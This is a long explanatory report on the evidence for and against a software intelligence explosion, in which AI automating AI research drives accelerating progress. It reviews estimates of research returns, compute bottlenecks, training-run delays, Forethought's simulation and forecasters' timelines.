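| Davidson and Houlden, for Forethought | Computer vision | Past data, adjusted for fixed compute and smarter AI | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Past growth in efficiency and research inputs | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
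| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | The same | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | Pooled efficiency growth against growth in laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1. It is also the most relevant estimate, since the first fully automated AI researchers will probably be built on language models. But the six rows provide less evidence than they seem to. Both Forethought papers draw heavily on earlier estimates by Besiroglu and his colleagues, and three rows rely on computer vision or chess, where researchers were improving much simpler systems.

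### Tadepalli's calibration

Tadepalli's estimate is the most recent and the easiest to break into its parts. He measures growth in log points a year, where 0.69 is one doubling a year. For research effort, he uses the growth in staff at leading AI companies since late 2022. One source gives 0.85 for OpenAI and another gives about 0.88 for AI laboratories, so he uses 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year.

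His efficiency estimate is the pooled rate described earlier. Half the weight goes to the inference-price estimate, which covers April 2024 to November 2025 and is the only one of the four that measures the cost of running AI. The three training estimates split the other half equally.

| Efficiency measure | Growth per year | Weight | r from this measure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices, open-weight models | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
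| Pretraining compute, language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training compute, image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that do not grow with scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Pooled | 0.92 | | 1.07 |

Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives 1.07. If efficiency growth were 7% lower, r would fall below 1.

With the inference estimate alone, r would be 1.36 instead of 1.07, a difference that has a large effect after several doublings of efficiency. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, each doubling takes about 4% less time than the last when r is 1.07, and 17% less when r is 1.36. The eleventh doubling would then take 64% as long as the first if r is 1.07, and 16% as long if r is 1.36. But the inference estimate is itself very uncertain, and its 90% confidence interval corresponds to an r between 0.5 and 2.2.

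The 0.09 figure lowers the pooled estimate a lot. It comes from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues described earlier, and it leaves out the two largest improvements of the period, the transformer and DeepMind's rule for dividing compute, because their advantage grows with scale. Both were real discoveries, so excluding them entirely makes research look less productive than it was, though there is a case for leaving out the part of their gains that came only from larger training runs. Without the 0.09 figure, and with the other weights kept in proportion, efficiency growth would be about 1.08 and r about 1.26.

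### The capability condition

In Tadepalli's model, progress must also raise the ceiling set by the tasks only people can do. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast AI is taking them over.

He uses METR's timings of skilled people on 96 tasks to estimate how working hours are spread across short and long tasks. On this estimate, each doubling of AI's time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. Software progress alone would then shrink the share of work that only people can do by about 69% a year. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, the capability returns are 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

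This estimate is well above the threshold of 1, but it depends on very little data about long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Public models have already reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so the calculation now has to extrapolate beyond the longest task in his sample. If he fits the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, the returns fall to about 1.4. Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution, so he borrows it from a model of the wider economy.

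Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of Tadepalli's estimates. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development work that needed more than high-level human supervision fell from 99% to 74%, a rate that would halve it in a year. Tadepalli's estimates imply a fall of about 92% a year from software and compute together. With Anthropic's slower rate, his formula would give capability returns of about 1, no higher than the efficiency returns.

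Five months of data from one company can't settle the question, and the answer depends on what counts as a task that AI can do. Naam points out that in Anthropic's data, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none of them fully autonomously.

### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each time drawing every input at random from the range he considered plausible. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them and the capability condition in 85%.

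| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the simulations in the top fifth for efficiency growth, and in none of those in the bottom fifth.

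The 49% is the share of simulations in which both conditions held. Tadepalli says it is not the chance of a software intelligence explosion. He chose the simulations' ranges to span the published evidence, and different ranges would change the result. For example, a rough calculation suggests that if he had relied on inference prices alone, the efficiency condition would have held in about three quarters of the simulations instead of 56%.

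The simulations also leave out the same factors as the model. Including compute for experiments could make an explosion less likely, while including superhuman research judgement could make it more likely.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In September 2026, Naam argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is 1, that puts its strength at about 0.1 to 0.2. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly and to become able to improve itself without people. But he thinks diminishing returns would prevent runaway improvement unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough. He calls his estimate tentative and says forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

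Some of his evidence is about how far AI is from doing research alone. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. If failures were independent, a model would complete ten such tasks in a row about 22% of the time. This is a good reason to expect full automation to come later, but it is weak evidence about r, which describes what happens after full automation.

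According to Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. He also argues that longer training and longer thinking bring steeply diminishing gains, so companies need ever more resources to keep progressing at the same pace.

The OpenAI figures alone produce a gap of the size Naam describes. AI activity rose 124-fold, or about seven doublings, while experiments rose 1.6-fold, or about two thirds of a doubling, so each doubling of AI activity came with only a tenth of a doubling in experiments. If experiments measure research effort, an r of 1.07 gives a loop strength of 0.10, and an r of 1.89 gives 0.18. This reconstruction is not Naam's own working, but it shows that someone could accept the published estimates of r and still find the loop 5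 to 10 times too weak.

The difference comes from how AI labour translates into research effort. Estimates of r measure how much efficiency improves when research effort doubles. To argue from these estimates to an explosion, Eth and Davidson assume that doubling the number of AI researchers also doubles research effort. The OpenAI figures suggest that doubling the number raises effort by about 7%.

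But those figures come from a company where people still choose the experiments and help agents that get stuck, so adding AI labour mostly means more agents waiting for people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also puts today's loop below the threshold, and predicts that it will strengthen as AI takes over more of the work. Tokens are a poor measure of labour too, since an agent that thinks for twice as long about the same experiment uses twice as many. And the experiments may have become more useful, which counting them wouldn't show. On the other hand, OpenAI's stock of chips grew over roughly the same period, so AI labour may not account for all of the 1.6-fold increase.

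### What would a million more agents add?

Naam's conclusion therefore depends on whether returns stay this low once AI does all the research. In his follow-up, he argues that they might. Agents working in parallel can solve many separate problems faster, but in the experiments he reviews, adding agents helps much less with harder problems. He thinks the best evidence on large teams shows logarithmic returns or worse, meaning that each doubling of the team adds at most a fixed amount.

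Returns like these would stop the loop even if ideas got harder to find quite slowly. Suppose research output rises by one unit whenever the number of agents doubles, while each doubling of efficiency needs 50% more research than the last. Over the first four doublings of efficiency, output is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the research needed is 1, 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4. The second and third doublings take 25% less time than the first, but the fifth takes about as long as the first, and the tenth takes almost four times as long. The same 50% increase led to an explosion in the earlier example, where doubling the number of researchers doubled research output.

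Naam says that Chan and colleagues assume far higher returns, with software improving about 2.6 times as fast when effective research labour doubles. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4 in the growth equation, although the standard version doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. In the logarithmic case, λ keeps falling towards zero. Different assumptions about λ account for much of the disagreement, and nobody has measured it for large teams of AI researchers doing open-ended research.

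History gives some reason to doubt the logarithmic case. The estimates of r come from periods when research effort was growing, so they already account for human researchers duplicating each other's work. For Naam to be right, extra AI agents would have to add much less than extra people did, or returns would have to get much worse in larger teams. Either is possible. Copies of one model may keep having the same ideas, while new employees bring different training and experience. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) similarly predicts that more agents and compute will bring more loss and repetition.

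Research also mixes the two kinds of work that Naam distinguishes. A company can test a thousand small changes to a training method in parallel, but a thousand agents may be little better than ten at inventing the next transformer. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. Naam replies that the number of agents OpenAI ran doesn't show how much the last 9,000 contributed.

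The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic, as *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI is already good at, where persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields produce many easy gains. He also expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work a week as a person, because it would work faster and never stop. This extra work affects the size of the initial jump more than it affects r, but r could stay high for some time if easy gains are plentiful.

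The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also found that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Neither finding rules out an explosion, because all the estimates of r already allow for ideas getting harder to find.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). An explosion requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave humans far behind. Thorstad considers it an extraordinary claim that this will happen, and argues that its defenders haven't supplied the strong evidence it needs.

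Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that growth of this kind usually runs into diminishing returns and bottlenecks. To keep doubling the density of computer chips, for example, the industry eventually needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess. More computing power or better algorithms might therefore raise intelligence much less than the proportionality thesis requires.

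The chip example supports his conclusion less well than it seems to. While the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, chip density doubled about 20 times. Output doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold of 1. Ideas became much harder to find, but if the chips had been doing the research themselves, the number of researchers would have grown fast enough to make up for it.

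The argument about linear gains depends on the scale used to measure capability. Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five more points on Epoch's capability index correspond to about a doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear progress on the index is exponential progress in time horizon. The relevant measure for the loop is how much research an AI can do, which chess ratings and benchmark scores don't capture.

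Thorstad's point about the burden of proof is harder to answer. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, which is enough reason to take an explosion seriously but is not the strong evidence he asks for. The estimates also cover only the past few years, and a long explosion would require r to stay above 1 through many more doublings.

### Counting researchers

All these estimates need a measure of research effort, usually headcount. Tadepalli lists several alternatives, which produce very different estimates when combined with his pooled efficiency growth of 0.92.

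| Measure of research effort | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| Software researchers, inferred from another model | 0.74 | 1.2 |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Staff and compute for experiments combined | 1.15 | 0.8 |

The choice between the leading companies and the whole sector matters because ideas spread. OpenAI's models benefit from research done elsewhere, so its own staff may have grown faster than the relevant research effort. The mismatch is worse for Tadepalli, whose main efficiency figure comes from open-weight models but whose staff figures come from the leading laboratories. The last row includes compute as well as people because some past progress came from running more and larger experiments.

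Measuring research effort by headcount also gives every employee equal weight. OpenAI's staff includes salespeople and lawyers. If their numbers grew faster than the research team, or if later hires were less productive than early ones, research effort grew more slowly than headcount and r is higher than estimated. But if AI tools made each researcher more productive, effort grew faster than headcount and r is lower. Tadepalli assumes AI supplied only a small share of research over the period he studied, which is reasonable for 2023 but less so for late 2025.

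Dividing the two growth rates gives r only if both have been steady for a while. The growth equation predicts that software progress will speed up gradually after a burst of hiring, so measuring too early captures the increase in staff but only part of the resulting progress, which makes r look too low. The AI companies' hiring boom began only in late 2022, so this bias could be substantial.

A few more years of the same data wouldn't solve all of these problems, because staff, compute and AI assistance have been growing together, which makes their effects hard to separate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes testing directly how these inputs affect software progress, since there are only a few short historical trends to infer it from.

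## Would a fixed stock of chips or slow training runs stop it?

A fixed stock of chips would probably stop a software intelligence explosion if progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If much smaller experiments are good enough, a fixed stock might only slow the explosion down. The main attempt to measure this from AI companies' spending gave opposite answers depending on which size of experiment the researchers assumed was needed. Slow training runs would probably delay an explosion by months without preventing it.

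### Why chips could hold research back

Researchers usually can't tell in advance which ideas will work, so they have to train models and compare the results, which takes compute. Millions of AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips could soon have far more ideas than they could test.

Experiments already take up most of the compute used to develop models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to training that did not directly produce a public model. This fits Kaplan's view that compute may be the most important resource for AI research.

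Past progress can't show directly how research would go without new chips, because compute was growing the whole time. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has recently grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Estimates of r that count only staff therefore attribute to staff some progress that came partly from having more chips. Growth in compute may also have kept making easy discoveries available, because at each new scale researchers could look for improvements that nobody had been able to try before. With a fixed stock of chips, these new easy discoveries would run out.

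AI researchers also run on chips, and a chip that is running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently thinks AI labour is worth giving up some experiments for. But the share must have started below 1% to grow that much, so its growth is weak evidence about how much compute is worth moving from experiments to AI labour.

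### How well can thinking replace computing?

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute for experiments. (Tadepalli's model uses an elasticity between research tasks, which is a different quantity.) Suppose research output is

(½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows how research output changes when research labour (L) grows and compute for experiments (C) stays the same. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, and σ is the elasticity.

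| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.7 | 2.4× | 4.5× | 5× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | about 30× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | no limit |

If the elasticity is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers only double the output, and adding more has almost no effect. If it is 2, the same increase raises output 266-fold, because the researchers can largely make up for the missing experiments with more thinking.

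An elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research output. Progress slows near that ceiling because ideas keep getting harder to find and research effort can no longer grow to match. An explosion could then happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who derived these conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

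If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is still that r must exceed 1. At an elasticity of exactly 1, compute limits research without capping it, and r must first be multiplied by labour's share of the work, which halves r if labour and compute have equal weights.

Equal weights may overstate labour's contribution. If a company divides its budget well, each input's share of spending roughly matches its contribution. Anson Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending, so they divide r by three. Their highest central estimate, for language models, falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

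### What companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. Their data run to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. For each company and year, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the price of compute and how much compute was used for research.

Their method measures how companies responded as chips became cheaper relative to staff. Suppose the price of compute halves compared with wages. If a company then uses twice as much compute per employee, the shares of its budget spent on compute and staff stay the same, and the elasticity is 1. If it uses more than twice as much, compute replaces labour easily, and if it uses less, poorly.

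In the baseline version, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58. Each halving of compute's relative price was associated with about six times as much research compute per employee. By this measure, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a fixed stock of chips would not stop an explosion.

The other version assumes that progress depends on how many experiments researchers can run at close to the size of the company's largest training run. Training runs grew so fast that such an experiment became much more expensive relative to hiring a researcher, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. If researchers could easily have replaced those experiments, companies would have hired more people instead. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but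 the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

So spending on compute could have grown either because compute had become cheap and companies bought more of it, or because they couldn't do without it and paid more for it.

The baseline rests on better data. However, accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. That is evidence against the baseline, though both versions could be wrong.

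The baseline estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, the baseline elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, and a value below 1 implies a ceiling. They nevertheless describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried.

The frontier version has a worse problem, which is that nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went to research each year. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run the same every year, so the data can't show how companies behave when that number changes, which is what the elasticity measures. With only four companies and fewer than 30 yearly observations, neither estimate should change anyone's view much.

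### Evidence from factories

Before Whitfill and Wu's paper, the argument relied on data from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that, at that value, a software explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold.

Tom Davidson replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). The economic estimates he knew of put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.45 to 0.87, and he gives several reasons to expect a higher figure for AI research. The estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an explosion would multiply labour by thousands. They also tend to cover short periods. If a factory doubles its workforce overnight, people get in each other's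 way, but given time it can reorganise to use them better. AI systems doing research might reorganise their work in days.

Manufacturing data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. That is only a guess, but it suggests that the quality of researchers matters a great deal.

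Davidson himself thinks the elasticity most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, and that the exact value within that range makes little difference until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. It seems to matter sooner in the table above, where a thousandfold increase in labour raises output 10-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32-fold at 1.

A commenter on the post offered a historical argument against low elasticities. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and the labour going into frontier research by only three or four. Companies have spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper. If compute and labour were poor substitutes for each other, labour should have become a severe bottleneck and that share should have fallen. Davidson found this compelling as an objection to the simple model, but less so if the scarce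 input is frontier-sized experiments, because the number of those has not grown nearly as much as compute.

### Forethought's replies

In Forethought's March 2025 report, Eth and Davidson had already given four reasons why a fixed stock of chips might not hold back AI researchers much.

One argument against the ceiling in the table is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month on models as good as GPT-3. After ten doublings of training efficiency, the same chips could run about 100,000. Compute for experiments would then grow along with AI labour, and the ceiling would disappear whatever the elasticity.

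This works only if experiments on GPT-3-level models remain useful as the company's best model improves. If researchers instead need experiments that each use 1% of the compute of its largest training run, the company can still run only 100 of them with that compute, because more efficient algorithms don't change the ratio. Most of the disagreement about compute is over which kind of experiment researchers will need.

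Davidson argues that frontier-sized experiments can't be essential to software progress, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world can therefore run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, yet software progress has not slowed. But the leading companies' share of the world's chips also grew, so each of them may still have run many. Davidson thinks the number per company fell too, though he is not confident.

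Another reply is that researchers can extrapolate from small runs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But it was predicting how a single training recipe would behave as it grew. Choosing between recipes is harder, because the one that works better at small scale can do worse at large scale, as Kaplan's 2020 rule for dividing compute did. Some skills also appear only in large models. For example, researchers can't use a model that can barely write code to test a method for improving an agent's work on long software projects.

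AI systems could also choose and run their experiments better. With abundant labour, they could check every experiment for bugs before starting it, stop it as soon as the result was clear and compare the result with all earlier findings. These gains seem likely, since human researchers don't have time to do all this. But if nine out of ten experiments now teach researchers nothing, even perfect selection would make the same compute only ten times as useful. After that, progress would again depend on how many experiments the systems could run.

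Finally, some improvements, such as better prompts, better tools and short fine-tuning runs, need little compute and no large experiments. Forethought cites an analysis in which single improvements of this kind often raised performance in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. Davidson adds that research can continue if even one route to progress keeps working, so a shortage of compute would have to block every route to stop it.

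Part of this argument is now out of date. In March 2025, Forethought could still treat the training done after pretraining as needing fairly little compute. Since then, developers have relied more and more on reinforcement learning to give models new skills, and it takes a lot of compute. Prompts, tools and kernels still take little compute to test, but kernels have limited room for improvement.

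Together, the replies make a low ceiling on research speed less likely, but they don't rule out a ceiling altogether. Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of r from between 1 and 4 to between about 0.5 and 2. The lower end applies if progress needs large experiments, and the upper end if methods that need little compute can achieve a lot. An elasticity of 1 with equal weights would also halve the original estimate. With compute's weight at two thirds, the range would be about 0.3 to 1.3.

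In April 2025, Davidson estimated a 10 to 40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defined an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. He would presumably give higher odds to a smaller acceleration.

### Experiments that could settle it

By autumn 2026, researchers still had no reliable estimate of how easily research labor can substitute for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, co-written by Whitfill, Wu and others, calls the pair's 2025 findings inconclusive and lists compute bottlenecks among the best evidence against acceleration. Tadepalli left compute for experiments out of his model, noting that estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. METR's finding of no significant bottleneck at Anthropic covers only the next 12 months, during which the company can keep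 adding chips.

A company could settle much of this by randomly assigning different amounts of labour and compute to its research teams, then comparing their progress. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed randomising compute budgets. The 2026 paper adds that companies could reduce the cost by varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people.

An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If a manager expected little from doubling either one alone but a lot from doubling both, that would suggest that researchers and compute are poor substitutes for each other. Managers' answers could be badly wrong, as Anthropic's staff polls on productivity probably were. They would also cover only a doubling, and an explosion would change the ratio of labour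 to compute by far more.

Testing whether small experiments predict the results of large ones is difficult because someone has to do the large run, and few organisations can afford one.

### Waiting for training runs

Even if AI researchers could run all the experiments they needed, they might have to wait months for each new generation of AI to finish training. If each generation can design only a somewhat better successor, these waits could add up.

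Suppose the first training run takes three months and each later run takes half as long as the one before. However many runs there are, their total time can't exceed 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 months. If each run is only 10% shorter than the last, the limit is 30 months. If runs can't get shorter, a company gets a new generation every three months. Progress could still be fast if each generation were much better than the last.

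Training runs could approach zero length only if the cuts stay large in proportion to the length of the run. Eth and Davidson say it is enough for each run to be somewhat faster than the last, but runs of 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125 months keep getting shorter and, if the pattern continues, never take less than two months. Even with large cuts, something else would soon become the limit. If the first run took three months and each later run took half as long as the one before, the tenth would take about four hours, probably less time than the company would need to test the new model.

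Developers can use efficiency gains to shorten a training run instead of building a more capable model. In Forethought's example, runs initially take two months, and then training becomes 30 times as efficient. Developers can split that gain between shorter runs and more capable models.

| How the developer uses the gain | Length of the run | Effective compute in the run |
|---|---|---|
| All on a more capable model | 60 days | 30× |
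| Some on each | 20 days | 10× |
| All on speed | 2 days | 1× |

The middle option gives the developer its new model 40 days earlier, but with a third of the effective compute. Based on the benchmark study's rough estimate of how capability rises with compute, described earlier, that reduction is equivalent to losing about four months of progress at the recent pace. This would be a bad trade today, but a good one if software were improving so fast that a model became outdated within weeks. Developers would therefore have strong reasons to choose shorter training runs in an explosion.

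Shorter training runs would still depend on continued efficiency gains. To halve the length of each run while doubling its effective compute, a developer needs software to become four times as efficient between one run and the next, and it has half as long to find each fourfold gain as it had for the last one. Shorter runs can therefore keep an accelerating loop going, but they can't make a slowing one speed up.

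In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note published by Forethought, Davidson tentatively concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

| Length of the first run | Time the explosion takes, compared with no retraining | Shortest duration without extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | about 3 times as long | more than 10 months |
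| 30 days | about twice as long | more than 7 months |

These delays come from a spreadsheet model and are longer than those predicted by Davidson's mathematical analysis, which assumed that training runs would already be very short by the point where the spreadsheet model starts. If training runs still take months when the explosion begins, the longer delays are the better estimate.

Better prompts, tools and low-level code don't require waiting for a new training run, and fine-tuning shortens the wait. But Forethought relies on mostly the same methods to get around the shortage of chips, so if their easy gains run out, both the chip shortage and slow training runs become harder to overcome.

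Experiments take time as well as chips, and some have to wait for the results of others. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford could not make unlimited software progress in five minutes, although the standard growth equation implies that they could. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version of the equation in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra researchers can add at any one time. This version is more realistic but harder to fit to data.

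## How fast and how far could it go, and what could slow it?

The most detailed public simulation gives about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Both figures depend mostly on a guess about how much research would speed up when AI first took it over. AI companies deliberately slowed some of their work in 2026, but the slowdowns that forecasters have modelled would delay full automation by only days or weeks.

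### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In August 2025, Forethought published a simulation by Davidson and Houlden. It begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing each input at random from a range.

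| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to software research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in pace for each doubling of AI labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden keep the growth equation from reaching infinity by lowering r by the same amount each time software doubles, so that it reaches zero when software can improve no further. With the middle values, r falls from 1.2 to 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, or a little under two orders of magnitude of improvement. Progress speeds up until then and slows down afterwards.

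The results are in years of AI progress at the recent pace. Effective training compute has grown about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold improvement counts as three years.

| Progress achieved | Chance it takes a year or less | Chance it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

For comparison, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 took about three years, and so did the step from GPT-3.5 to o3.

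The initial speed-up accounts for most of this. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so if software improves 8 times as fast and chips add nothing, AI advances 4 times as fast as before. If that pace stayed constant, the first year would bring four years of progress. If r instead starts at 1.2 and declines, the total rises to only a little over four years, by a rough calculation.

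The simulation's range for the initial speed-up also gives almost exactly the published headline odds if the pace then stays constant. To fit three years of progress into one, software would have to improve 6 times as fast as before, and about 60% of the range lies above that. To fit ten years into one, it would have to improve 20 times as fast, and about 17% of the range lies above that. The feedback loop can matter a lot in an individual run, but acceleration and slowdown roughly cancel out across all the runs.

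So the result is about as reliable as the range of 2 to 32. Davidson and Houlden considered several kinds of evidence for that range. Five AI researchers' direct estimates of the overall speed-up imply software progress about 10 times as fast. Their separate estimates for each source of speed-up imply 28 times, and a simple economic model gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements. Eth and Davidson had earlier guessed a three- to sixfold speed-up, which at a constant pace would bring only one and a half to three years of progress in the first year.

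### How much better could software get?

Software improvements on a fixed set of chips must eventually reach a limit, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like a leading scientist. Forethought estimates how far away that limit is by comparing AI training with human learning.

By one estimate, a person's brain performs roughly 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. Davidson and Houlden suppose that developers will use 10^28 operations to train the first AI that can fully automate AI research. If that AI is about as good as a human expert, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient as the AI's training. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that it is between 100 and 1 million times as efficient.

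They then ask how much better than human learning a learning process could be, and multiply their guesses for seven kinds of improvement:

| Improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data than one lifetime provides | 10–100,000× |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3–10× |
| Better-quality material | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
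| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3–10× |
| A better learning algorithm | 3–30× |
| Copies that share their thoughts directly, without language | 3–10× |

The low guesses multiply to almost 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and might count some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 11.

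This is a weak basis for an estimate. DeepMind trained transformers to find how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, and the largest entry in the table comes from applying the resulting rule to the human brain. The brain has about 10^14 connections between its cells but receives only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, if it takes in one a second. Under the rule, a language model with 10^14 parameters should get about two million times as much data. Nobody knows whether brains follow the same rule, or whether one piece of data a second is the right count.

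The starting point of 10^28 operations may also be out of date. If Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Kaplan says, the first fully automated researcher might need far fewer than 10^28. If it needed 10^26, the gap to human learning would shrink from four orders of magnitude to two, and the midpoint would fall from 11 to 9.

Gains this large have no historical precedent, either. Davidson and Houlden cite a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2, and know of no example much bigger. Erdil and Barnett doubt that an explosion would continue past a tenfold gain, or about one year of progress at the recent pace.

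The exact limit on software improvement affects the eventual size of the explosion more than it affects the first year. With the other inputs at their middle values, lowering the limit from 11 orders of magnitude to 6 reduces progress in the first year from a little over four years' worth to between three and four. But in this model, software must be able to improve by at least ten orders of magnitude to make ten years' worth of progress, however long that takes.

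Davidson and Houlden also assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in recent years. They say they have little confidence in the specific numbers, and they don't account for the possibility that a new kind of AI improves much faster or that current methods stop working.

### When could it start?

The simulation starts at full automation, so it doesn't predict when that will happen. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, tries to predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. That is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

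On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected this to happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI that can do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Their views had changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. At that time Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest reason for the later change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

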